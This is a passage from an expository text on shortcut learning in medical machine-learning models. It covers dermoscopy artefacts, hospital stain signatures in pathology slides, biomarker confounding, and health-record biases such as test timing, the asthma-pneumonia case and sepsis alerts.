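| Everything | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
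| Box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With most of the image covered, the networks still had an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.5, or chance level, on entirely black images. Bissoto and colleagues compare the 0.711 with an AUC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists, but the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, so the comparison doesn't show that a network given images without the lesion outperforms a doctor who can see it.

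Artefacts don't account for all of the 0.711 AUC, either. The researchers wanted the large box to hide the lesion's size, which is a genuine sign of melanoma, but they enlarged the box when a lesion needed it and centred it on the lesion, so its size and position still carried information. With the average background, only the box's size and position should differ between patients, and the AUC was still 0.598. The rise from 0.598 to 0.711 must come from the visible strip of skin and whatever lies on it. Some of that rise may also be legitimate, since the skin around a lesion can provide medical context.

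The first row of the table better shows how much an ordinary network depends on the background. Removing the background lowered the AUC by about 0.05 when the lesion was visible. A network can evidently learn a good deal from the background alone, but it gets most of its performance from inside the lesion's outline when both are available. However, replacing the background doesn't remove the hair, bubbles and rulers that sometimes lie across the lesion.

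Bissoto and colleagues gave the neural networks maps of the patterns that dermatologists look for inside a lesion, such as streaks and pigment networks. Adding the maps to the full images did not improve the results, and neural networks given only the maps did worse than those given only the surrounding skin.

### Which artefacts are responsible?

To find the cause, Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven artefacts by hand (dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and plasters) in the ISIC images and in 872 images from a teaching atlas. Networks recognised the artefacts easily. In the ISIC images, they reached an AUC of 0.98 for rulers, ink and plasters, and still reached 0.88 for rulers and 0.81 for ink when 90% of the image was covered.

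Yet the artefacts were only modestly correlated with the diagnosis. Perhaps the networks combine several weak cues, but Bissoto and colleagues think the main causes are more likely to be subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites earlier work that found black frames and ruler marks were strongly correlated with whether a lesion was malignant. Both findings may be right, because the correlation depends on which images a dataset includes.

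Researchers are still labelling these artefacts in the larger datasets. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) annotated ink and dark corners by hand in the ISIC 2019 dataset, which has 25,331 training images. They labelled hair and rulers by correcting a network's output.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) identifies units that respond to scale bars, blue plasters and red skin in a network trained on skin lesions. The network used the scale bar slightly more for melanoma than for other diagnoses, but it relied strongly on red skin and blue plasters as evidence for the "other" class. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) examined colour calibration charts in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. These charts made a network's predictions unreliable, according to the editorial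 *Special Issue on "Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis Using Machine Learning"*.

A shortcut is more dangerous when it leads a model towards a harmless diagnosis. *From What to How* (2025) tested a simple melanoma classifier built on WhyLesion-CLIP, a model pretrained on skin images and text. The classifier treated a red or pink background as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers altered the redness of the test images, its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. The average of the two accuracies fell by only about three percentage points, so the average alone would not have shown that the classifier now missed twice as many melanomas. However, redness inside a lesion can be a genuine diagnostic sign, and changing the colour of an image may affect that too.

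### Stain and scanner as a hospital's signature

Shortcuts in tissue slides are usually less obvious than a ruler in a skin photograph. A laboratory usually stains a thin slice of tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then produces a very large digital image. The exact colours depend on the dyes, the staining time, the thickness of the slice and the scanner, so each hospital's methods leave an acquisition signature across the whole slide.

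Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied this signature in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias*. They used slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American archive to which many hospitals contributed. Networks could easily identify which hospital a slide came from, even after standard methods had evened out the colours. Survival, mutations and tumour stage also differed between hospitals, so both conditions for a shortcut were present. Patients' ethnicity also differed between hospitals, and a network could infer it from the signature.

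Developers usually split patients at random, which hides this problem because slides from every hospital end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose half the slides come from hospitals where 60% of tumours have a given mutation, and half from hospitals where 20% do. A model that recognises only the hospital will have an AUC of about 0.71 on a random split. If each hospital's slides all go into either the training set or the test set, the model is tested only on hospitals it wasn't trained on, and its AUC should be about 0.5.

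Howard and colleagues developed a procedure that divides the data in this second way while keeping the groups as balanced as possible. Measured accuracy was lower for several of the predicted features, including some mutations, which suggests that random splits had inflated it. The model may have based its predictions partly on which hospital a slide came from, or it may be less accurate on tissue with an unfamiliar stain.

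### Foundation models and the medical centre

Many developers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on a huge number of slides, mostly without diagnostic labels. They feed its internal features into a small classifier. Ideally, training on so many slides would teach the network to ignore differences in staining.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten pathology foundation models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. For each image, they found the images with the most similar features. They then calculated the ratio of neighbours showing the same kind of tissue from a different centre to neighbours showing a different kind of tissue from the same centre. This ratio, which they call the robustness index, was above one for only one model, and only slightly. The features predicted the medical centre more accurately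 than they predicted the tissue or cancer type.

As with the chest X-ray networks that Compton and colleagues examined, these features can contain information about the hospital without classifiers relying on it. De Jong and colleagues therefore looked at the mistakes of classifiers built on the features. The classifiers tended to mistake an image for one of a different cancer from the same centre, so the centre affected their predictions.

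A larger study by an overlapping group, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), covered 20 models and 34 medical centres. It found robustness deficits in every model, some much larger than others. Correcting the features afterwards reduced the resulting diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them.

### Predicting one mutation through another

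Some shortcuts are in the tumour itself, so they would remain even if hospitals removed every trace of stain and scanner from their slides. They matter most for models that predict biomarkers, which are measurable properties of a tumour, such as a mutation, that help doctors choose a treatment. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* explains that molecular tests for biomarkers are slow and expensive, and that a biopsy may not leave enough tissue for them. A model that could predict biomarkers from a routine slide would be very useful. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* covers 110 studies of this idea in cancers of the digestive system alone.

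Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, tested whether such models detect the biomarker they are meant to predict. They studied 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They first identified which biomarkers occur together more or less often than expected by chance. They trained models to predict each biomarker from slides, then remeasured the AUC among patients who had the same status on a related biomarker, the same tumour grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks) or a similar number of mutations.

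One of their examples is the gene BRAF, which is often mutated in colorectal tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model can therefore predict BRAF mutations by recognising tumours with MSI. According to the researchers' replies in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, the AUC for BRAF dropped substantially within groups of the same MSI status, and the AUC for MSI dropped similarly within groups of the same BRAF status.

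In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 colorectal tumours have MSI. Of these, 60 have a BRAF mutation, compared with 40 of the other 850. A model that detects only MSI has an AUC of 0.75 for BRAF overall, but 0.5 within either group. It misses the 40 patients who have the mutation without MSI and wrongly flags the 90 who have MSI without the mutation.

Patients could get the wrong drug because of these errors. MSI predicts a good response to certain immunotherapies, whereas doctors treat the most common BRAF mutation with drugs that block the proteins involved. A model that can't separate the two may have a high AUC and still not help doctors choose between the treatments.

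This shortcut is biological because both the BRAF mutation and MSI arise in the tumour. If they share an origin in the way some tumours develop, the diagram is BRAF ← tumour origin → MSI → tissue appearance. The path from BRAF to the image is a backdoor path, but it contains no hospital, scanner or dye, so it would stay open even after normalising the stain or keeping each hospital's slides entirely in the training set or the test set. A model that relies on this shortcut can also pass an external test, because the two biomarkers may occur together at the new hospital too. It fails when the mix of tumours changes, or for a patient who has one biomarker without the other.

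### Tumour grade as a shortcut

Tumor grade has a similar effect. In breast cancer, the AUC for predicting TP53 mutations was 0.84 across all grades and about 0.73 within grades. The researchers trained a separate model for each grade in this comparison, so smaller training sets may account for part of the drop. The main analysis doesn't have this problem because they divided only the test cases.

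They also took models trained on endometrial cancers from TCGA and tested them on a second archive, CPTAC. The AUCs below are for two models that predict TP53 mutations, one trained to predict only TP53 and the other to predict several biomarkers at once. Both used features from TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slides and their reports.

| Model | TCGA, all cases | TCGA, high grade | CPTAC, all cases | CPTAC, high grade |
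|---|---|---|---|---|
| One biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Another model's AUC for high-grade cases was 0.70 in TCGA and 0.36 in CPTAC, so it mostly ranked the CPTAC patients backwards. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to TP53 mutations being more common in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less common in them in CPTAC. That can't be the whole explanation, because every tumour in the comparison was high-grade, so grade alone could not have ranked them. Hospitals, stains and scanners probably differed between the archives too, so the signatures that Howard and colleagues described may explain part of the drop. The drops within a single archive are clearer evidence of biological shortcuts.

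Pathologists already grade tumours, so a model that relies heavily on grade may tell doctors little they don't know. In some tasks, the models scored just over 80%, compared with around 75% for a prediction from grade alone, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. The models therefore added only about five points to what grade alone could predict, though that could still be useful.

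### What the reviewers objected to

One reviewer asked whether the results were limited to the two kinds of model in the original manuscript. In response, Dawood and colleagues added the experiments with TITAN, and the drops within groups persisted. Another reviewer suggested building the links between biomarkers into the models. The model that predicted several biomarkers at once did this in a simple way. It performed somewhat better in CPTAC but did not solve the problem. More elaborate designs might do better, but the researchers left them for future work.

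The second reviewer also suspected that differences between patient populations, rather than biology, explained the results. Dawood and colleagues replied that breast cancer patients with and without a given biomarker were similar in age and sex, and differed at most moderately in race. They also repeated the analysis on 717 White patients. Among these patients, the AUC for the oestrogen receptor, a biomarker that guides hormone treatment, was 0.85 overall and 0.66 for those with grade 1 tumours. These findings make demographics an unlikely explanation, at least for breast cancer, but they don't rule out differences between hospitals.

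The first reviewer asked why oncologists would accept a prediction that is 90% accurate when they can already stain a tumour directly for the oestrogen receptor. Dawood and colleagues agreed that slide-based models should not replace such tests for now. They think the models could help in deciding which patients to test first, in research on old samples, and where too little tissue is left for anything else. A third reviewer asked how accurate a model would have to be for clinical use. The researchers declined to name a single AUC, because the answer depends on how common the biomarker is and how serious an error would be. They argued that to replace a molecular test, a model would have to match it in prospective studies at several hospitals and perform equally well across the subgroups.

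## How do health records mislead models about risk?

A model that reads X-rays has to infer the department or urgency of an order from traces in the image. An electronic health record, the hospital's file of a patient's tests, diagnoses, drugs and notes, contains these facts explicitly. Nearly every entry exists because somebody decided to make it. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* that the record documents what happened and when, but not why.

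A blood test appears in the record if a clinician thought it worth ordering. The test's presence, the time of day and the time since the previous test can therefore help predict the patient's outcome, whatever the result. Diagnosis codes also depend on decisions. The date beside a diabetes code is the day a doctor made the diagnosis, not the day the disease began. A clinic may have to enter a code for sleep apnoea before an insurer will pay for the examination, so the code doesn't always mean that the patient has the condition.

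### A normal result at four in the morning

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well the ordering of a test predicts survival on its own. They studied 272 kinds of laboratory test, using the records of all 669,452 patients under 90 whom two large Boston hospitals saw in a single year. For each patient and each kind of test, they picked one result from that year at random. They predicted whether the records would list the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

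The white blood cell count, a common test for infection and blood disease, illustrates the pattern. Patients with a normal count had a survival rate of 94.3%, compared with 86.7% for a low count and 87.9% for a high one. That is what a doctor would expect, but the gap can vanish or even reverse when the tests come from different times:

| Normal count | Survival | Abnormal count | Survival (low / high) |
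|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at 4 am | 85.4% | Taken at 4 pm | 93.0% / 91.4% |
| Taken on a Sunday | 87.8% | Taken on a Wednesday | 87.4% / 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | At least a year after the last test | 97.4% / 95.3% |

A blood test at 4 am can predict a worse outcome without causing it, because doctors mostly see sick patients at that hour. A repeat test within a day can also predict a worse outcome, because doctors rarely order one unless something worries them. Kervezee and colleagues draw this relationship as time of test ← health status → outcome, a backdoor path through a common cause.

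Hospital routine also explains part of the association between the hour of a blood test and survival. Staff usually draw blood in the early morning, so a 4 am test may mark someone who is staying in hospital. When Agniel and colleagues separated inpatients from other patients, the association weakened but did not disappear. Some blood values also vary over the day for biological reasons, and the study could not separate this effect from that of the hospital's schedule.

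Simply having the test was significantly associated with whether patients survived for 233 of the 272 tests, after adjusting for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. Patients were more likely to survive if they had one of the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

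The study's best-known figure is that timing predicted survival better than the result did for 68% of tests. For 210 of the 272 tests, the researchers could build models from two consecutive measurements. One model used the results and any flags marking them as abnormal, and another used the hour, the weekday and the interval between the measurements. Both also used the patient's age, sex and race. For 36 tests, neither model predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. Timing did better than the results for 118 of the remaining 174, which is 68% of those tests but 56% of all 210.

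Much of this comes from the interval between tests. The interval was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, compared with 56 for the result and 47 for the hour. When the researchers used only one test per patient, which removed the interval, the result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour for 104. For some tests, including troponin, a marker of heart damage, and lactate, the results predicted better than the timing even when the interval was available.

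The models were deliberately simple. One or two blood results are weak predictors of whether somebody will be alive three years later, and a fuller model would also include diagnoses and drugs. The study therefore doesn't show that timing would still predict survival better than test results in such a model, but it does show that training on raw records strongly rewards a model for learning the hospital's habits. In a second analysis, which predicted readmission within 30 days, timing predicted better than results for 56 of 70 tests.

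### Tests that nobody ordered

The absence of a test is informative too. Many datasets fill the empty cell with a zero. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) examined records of 14,199 pneumonia patients in which a zero meant that staff had not measured a value or had assumed it was normal. The model assigned a lower risk of death to patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, presumably because doctors had not ordered the test for patients who looked well.

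Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, and no patient in the dataset had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model had therefore learned from data in which a normal heart rate looked the same as a missing measurement.

A zero recorded for a missing test result suggests low risk only if a doctor has examined the patient and decided against the test. Patients who have just arrived also have no results. A model that treats missing results as a sign of health will underestimate the risk of these new arrivals, who may be the patients it was built to triage.

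Staff may also test patients more or less often depending on their demographic group. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) set out to compare how often staff measured and recorded clinical variables in different groups, since differences can reflect clinicians' implicit bias. In *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024) also list clinicians' unconscious bias as a source of error in records. If staff test one group less than its health warrants, a model that equates few tests with good health will underestimate that group's risk.

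### Asthma as protection against pneumonia

The best-known misleading record concerns a treatment. In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home, which is cheaper and, for them, safer. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors.

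Another method produced readable rules, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues recount that this pattern was real in the data. Patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

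The diagram has at least three routes from asthma to death:

- asthma → weaker lungs → death, which raises the risk
- asthma → intensive care → death, which lowers it
- asthma → earlier visit to a doctor → death, which also lowers it

None of these is a backdoor path, because each starts with an arrow out of asthma. Asthma led to fewer deaths under the care these hospitals gave. An internal test would therefore confirm the rule, and so would an external test at any hospital that treats asthma with the same caution.

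In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) analysed pneumonia records from 1989. After adjusting for the other recorded risk factors, they found that the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and over 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain.

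### When the model decides who is admitted

An invented example shows what happens when a hospital acts on the rule. Of 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, 900 go to intensive care, of whom 7% die, and 100 are treated at home, of whom 25% die. That makes 63 + 25 = 88 deaths, or 8.8%, compared with 11% among patients without asthma. The odds of death are about 22% lower with asthma, close to the real figure.

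Now the hospital adopts a model trained on these records and sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 10%. The model correctly gives the asthma patients 8.8%, so all 1,000 go home. If the 25% holds for all of them, 250 die instead of 88.

The model estimated this quantity, summed over the kinds of care t:

P(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, t) × P(t | asthma)

The decision about admission needs only one part of the sum, the risk if the patient stays at home. When the hospital acts on the whole sum, it changes P(t | asthma), the share of asthma patients who receive each kind of care, so a prediction that was accurate before is no longer accurate.

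Even the 25% is probably too low, because doctors in the old system would have sent home the patients with the mildest disease. The 900 who went to intensive care might have done worse at home than the 100 who were sent home. The records contain too few asthma patients who went without intensive care to check this. Retraining wouldn't resolve it either. A model trained on the year of 250 deaths would send every asthma patient to intensive care, their death rate would fall to about 7%, and a model trained on the new records would send them home again.

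This did not happen to any real patient. Logistic regression had learned the same thing about asthma as the neural networks, but the project's researchers chose it because they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They also knew ways to correct the neural networks, such as leaving out the asthma variable or the asthma patients, but they worried about patterns they had not noticed. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received more intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home, and nobody could tell by inspecting it.

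The worry seems to have been justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on one of the project's datasets. The model adds up separate risk curves for each variable and for a few pairs of variables, so a doctor can inspect each curve and delete or redraw it. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients in these two groups, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care, but they call for further investigation before anyone edits the curves.

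Redrawing a curve requires knowledge from outside the data. For example, a doctor may be sure that asthma doesn't protect against pneumonia but not know how much risk to add for it.

### Better treatment, more misleading records

Lengerich and colleagues found similar reversals in three versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital that spans about three decades, so the problem is not limited to old data. A healthy level of sodium in the blood is 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre. The risk of death rises above that range, as expected, but starts to fall at about 150. In all three versions, patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145.

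The newest version also records treatments, and doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the levels where the risk fell. The likely explanation is that they treat severe cases more aggressively than mild ones. According to Lengerich and colleagues, any accurate model trained on these data will learn that the severe form is less dangerous than the moderate one. A hospital that used such a model to allocate treatment could withhold it from the patients who benefit most.

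The reversal for creatinine, another marker of kidney function, has become stronger over the years. In the newest data, risk peaks at moderately raised levels and drops sharply at very high ones, where doctors more often use continuous dialysis. Some of these patients may also have had kidney failure for years and come to intensive care for a less serious reason, so treatment during the stay may explain only part of the drop. If treatment is the main cause, though, improvements in treatment make these records more misleading, because the patients who receive it appear to be at lower risk.

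Other patterns have faded. In the oldest version, the risk of death rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen went from 20 to 35 milligrams per decilitre, but in the newer ones the rise is much smaller, probably because treatment has improved. A model trained on the old records would have overestimated this rise in risk for later patients.

### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

Treatment changes the outcome in the asthma example, and in early-warning systems, records of treatment can also be the model's input. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early antibiotics save lives. Many hospitals run software that recalculates each inpatient's risk of sepsis throughout the stay and alerts staff when it is high. The software may use laboratory results, vital signs and drug orders. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will order blood cultures, lactate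 tests and antibiotics, and those orders can then trigger the alert, along the path infection → doctor's suspicion → orders → alert.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 inpatients develop sepsis. Doctors order blood cultures for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. A model that only checks for a culture order has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUC of 0.85. But before the order, it gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. It never raises an alert for the ten patients whose sepsis nobody suspected.

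Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, supplies one of the most widely installed sepsis models. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

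A low AUC alone doesn't show that a model relies on a shortcut. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from a test of the Epic model at the same university. The AUC was about 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but fell to roughly chance when only predictions made before clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion were counted. Some of that fall may have causes other than a shortcut, since doctors recognise the most obvious cases first and the model has less information early in a stay. Whatever the cause, the model performed poorly in the only period when an alert is useful.

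The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model to rely less on antibiotic orders and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data. The revised model relies less on one direct sign of the doctor's suspicion, but laboratory tests can still reveal it. Local training may improve accuracy but also fit the model more closely to local ordering habits, so a hospital would still need to evaluate the predictions made before its clinicians acted.

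### Notes and electrocardiograms

Clinical notes can mislead a model in the same way, perhaps more so, because clinicians write their suspicions in them. A model that predicts sepsis from notes can rely on the phrase "started on antibiotics", and one that predicts death can rely on a discussion of palliative care. A discharge summary is an even worse input because its writer already knows how the stay ended.

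Treatment also shows up in electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. A pacemaker leaves sharp spikes in the trace, and digoxin, a drug for heart failure and irregular heartbeat, changes its shape. A model trained to detect heart failure could learn to detect the pacemaker or the drug instead, much as pneumothorax models learned to detect the chest drain. It could then miss heart failure in patients who have not been diagnosed.

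These examples are derived from the causal diagram, not from an experiment, so they show which shortcuts to test for but not how much any particular model relies on them. For notes, one check is to use only text written before the first related order. For electrocardiograms, a developer can compare the model's performance in treated and untreated patients.

### How much comes from measurement patterns alone?

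Developers can estimate how much ordering habits contribute to a model's predictions by training a second model on only the timing of measurements, without their results. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) included such a control. The study used 2.8 million laboratory values from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital. Its main model used 10 to 30 days of results to predict which of 162 complications would be newly recorded within two years.

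The researchers tried to keep doctors' suspicions out of the data. They used only 39 routine tests, averaged repeats from the same day, and used a separate network to fill in every missing value, so the main model received no marker of which tests staff had ordered. A network might still distinguish filled-in values from real ones if they look more typical, though the researchers think it cannot recover the orders. The data still included the number and spacing of the days with measurements.

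The main model's AUC averaged 0.734 over the 91 complications with enough cases to measure. A second model, given no laboratory values, averaged 0.649, almost two-thirds of the way from chance (0.5) to the main model's score. It used the number of measurements and the time they spanned, but apparently also the patient's age and sex, so its score can't be attributed to measurement patterns alone.

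Two-thirds of the main model's performance doesn't necessarily come from counting tests, because sicker patients have both more tests and worse results. The main model may get from the values what the small one gets from the counts. To test this, Lübberstedt and colleagues scrambled which test each value belonged to, so that the model might receive a sodium level in place of albumin. The number and spacing of the measurement days stayed the same, but the average AUC fell to 0.57.

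They conclude that the model relies on the test values and not on the fact that tests were ordered. The experiment rules out that the model mostly counts tests, because such a model would have kept most of its score. It can't rule out a smaller contribution from the counts, because nonsensical values could have disturbed the predictions enough to hide it.

As a third control, the researchers left out complications recorded within 90 days of the last measurement, because blood tests shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the investigation that led to it. The AUC for death barely changed, from 0.697 to 0.696. Type 2 diabetes had the lowest AUC, at 0.589. The AUC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062, but this drop is hard to interpret because the exclusion also removed patients who had one infection within the 90 days and another later.

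Filling in missing values barely changed the model's AUC in Munich. On two American datasets, skipping this step lowered the AUC slightly, by 0.021 on MIMIC and 0.015 on a myeloma registry. We would expect this if the pattern of missing tests carries information that differs between hospitals, but the differences are small and could have other causes.

### When clinicians' behaviour is useful information

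Agniel and colleagues want developers to treat ordering habits as information rather than noise. An order at 4 am reflects the doctor's "experience, intuition, and assessment", which often appear nowhere else in the record. For 127 of the 210 pairs of tests, the results and the timing together predicted survival better than either did alone. Insurance claims list tests without results, so Agniel and colleagues suggest that researchers who have only claims could infer which results were abnormal from how soon doctors repeated the test.

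The model that Caruana and colleagues built in the same study to predict hospital readmission within 30 days supports this view. Its strongest predictors are the numbers of recent visits. One patient with a predicted risk of 93% had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year. Very frequent outpatient visits, however, lowered the predicted risk, because many of these patients come in for dialysis once or twice a week and so already receive regular care. All these visits happened before discharge, so the information is available in time to arrange extra support.

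Even the asthma pattern has a legitimate use. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract by Caruana's group, calls it "not necessarily right or wrong". An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care, for example, needs the lower figure for asthma patients, though a hospital deciding whom to admit does not.

The defence fails when the prediction comes after the decision it is supposed to inform. A score that rises because a doctor has ordered blood cultures can't prompt that doctor to think of sepsis. It may still help someone else, such as a manager who has to find an intensive-care bed, but a hospital that buys it as an early warning is being alerted to something its own staff already suspected.

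A model that predicts risk from the timing of tests also fails when ordering habits change. Suppose 500 patients a year have a 4 am blood test because a doctor is worried, and 30% of them die. The hospital then introduces a routine 4 am test for another 4,500 inpatients, of whom 6% die. The death rate among patients tested at 4 am falls to (150 + 270) / 5,000, or 8.4%, although no patient's health has changed. A model that learned the 30% rate will now overestimate these patients' risk more than threefold on average.

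Clinicians' habits change for many reasons. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new diagnoses, and more than a dozen countries have run campaigns against unnecessary tests. The researchers warn that a model built on these habits might work only at the hospitals that supplied the data, and that its developers would need to update it as care changes.

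A risk model can itself make health records misleading. If its alerts lead nurses and doctors to order more tests, the number of tests reflects earlier alerts as well as clinical concern. A patient with one false alarm may then get extra blood tests, and a model that treats more tests as a sign of risk will raise the patient's score again.

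## When is it wrong for a model to use such information?

A patient's earlier hospital visits help to predict readmission even though they don't make the patient ill, and few people would object to a model that uses them. A prediction only has to be accurate, so it can rely on any stable association, whereas a causal explanation has to be right about what would happen if somebody intervened. The same argument applies to scanners, departments and order priorities, so a model isn't obviously at fault for using them.

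*No Fair Lunch* compares a model that reads age from a brain scan with doctors, who also rely on risk factors and other background facts. Forcing such a model to ignore age would worsen its predictions about Alzheimer's disease.

### What the scanner is worth

In the invented hospital with two scanners, pneumonia was present in 40% of the 1,000 portable X-rays and 4% of the 1,000 fixed ones, and a white patch in the lung was a useful but imperfect sign of it. A model that uses both the patch and the scanner has an AUC of 0.92 there, and using only the patch lowers the AUC to 0.85.

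The table shows the errors both models make if they report pneumonia whenever the probability they learned at the first hospital is above 50%. The second hospital also takes 1,000 X-rays on each machine, but its pneumonia rate is 22% for both machines.

| Hospital and model | Pneumonia missed (portable / fixed) | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, patch only | 80 / 8 | 156 | 244 |
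| First, patch and scanner | 80 / 40 | 60 | 180 |
| Second, patch only | 44 / 44 | 156 | 244 |
| Second, patch and scanner | 44 / 220 | 78 | 342 |

At the first hospital, the model that uses the scanner makes about a quarter fewer errors than the one that doesn't. Anyone who expects conditions there to stay the same has a good reason to keep using it. At the second hospital, it makes 40% more errors. The same would happen at the first hospital if staff changed their rules about who gets a portable scan. Comparing AUCs at the second hospital would not reveal the problem, because both models score 0.85 there.

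The errors also fall on particular patients. Even at the first hospital, the model with fewer errors overall misses all 40 patients who have pneumonia and were scanned on the fixed machine. If the cut-off were lowered to 20%, the model would report every patch and make the same errors as the simpler one, but a hospital that looked only at total errors would have no reason to lower it.

A third problem is that the doctor at the bedside may count the same fact twice, as the simulated reader did with hip fractures. The doctor knows that the scan is portable and may raise the model's 84% further for that reason, although the 84% already reflects it.

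### Why removing the information can't be free

If these problems outweigh the gain in accuracy, an obvious remedy is to train the model so that it can't use information about the scanner. Fair representation learning, a family of methods developed to keep traits such as race and sex out of predictions, can be used for this. A representation is the numbers that a network computes from an image before its last layer turns them into a prediction. The methods are designed to make these numbers independent of the trait, or in this case the scanner, while retaining all other information.

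*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) points out that people use fair representation learning for different purposes. Some want equal rates of positive predictions in every group, the original purpose. Others want the best possible accuracy for each group, either on data like the training data or on data where a misleading association has disappeared. The paper proves that these methods cannot improve accuracy on data like the training data.

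The proof uses the earlier division of an image into X_Z, which the disease produces, and X_A, which reveals the attribute A. It also uses the mutual information I(A; R), which is how much knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about A. This is zero if A and R are independent.

Removal is "effective" if the ordinary representation contains information about the attribute in the training data and the stripped one contains none:

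I(A; R_ordinary) > I(A; R_stripped) = 0

It is "harmless" if, in the test data, the stripped representation is as informative about the label Y as the whole image:

I(Y; R_stripped) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A)

The argument then has four steps:

1. A well-trained ordinary network keeps what helps to predict the label and drops the rest. If its representation contains information about A, that information must have helped, so the no-bias condition fails in the training data.
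2. A stripped representation can't depend on X_A, so the network computes it from X_Z alone. Computation can't add information, so I(Y; R_stripped) is at most I(Y; X_Z).
3. The information in the whole image is I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z), where the second term is what X_A adds once X_Z is known. Removal can be harmless only if this term is zero, which means that the no-bias condition holds in the test data.
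4. If the training and test data have the same distribution, the condition can't fail in one and hold in the other. Removal therefore can't be both effective and harmless.

At the first hospital, a model that doesn't use information about the scanner can't exceed an AUC of 0.85, so removing that information reduces accuracy. If portable and fixed scans had the same rate of pneumonia, removing the information wouldn't reduce accuracy, but using it wouldn't have improved an ordinary network's predictions either.

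Making a representation fully independent of the scanner can remove more information than the proof requires. At the first hospital, the patch appears in 38% of portable scans and 13% of fixed ones, because more of the portable patients have pneumonia. A representation that contains the patch therefore carries information about the scanner, and making it independent of the scanner would also remove part of the disease signal. A milder version of the method requires independence only among patients with the same label, which would allow the model to keep the patch in this example.

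### What the proof assumes

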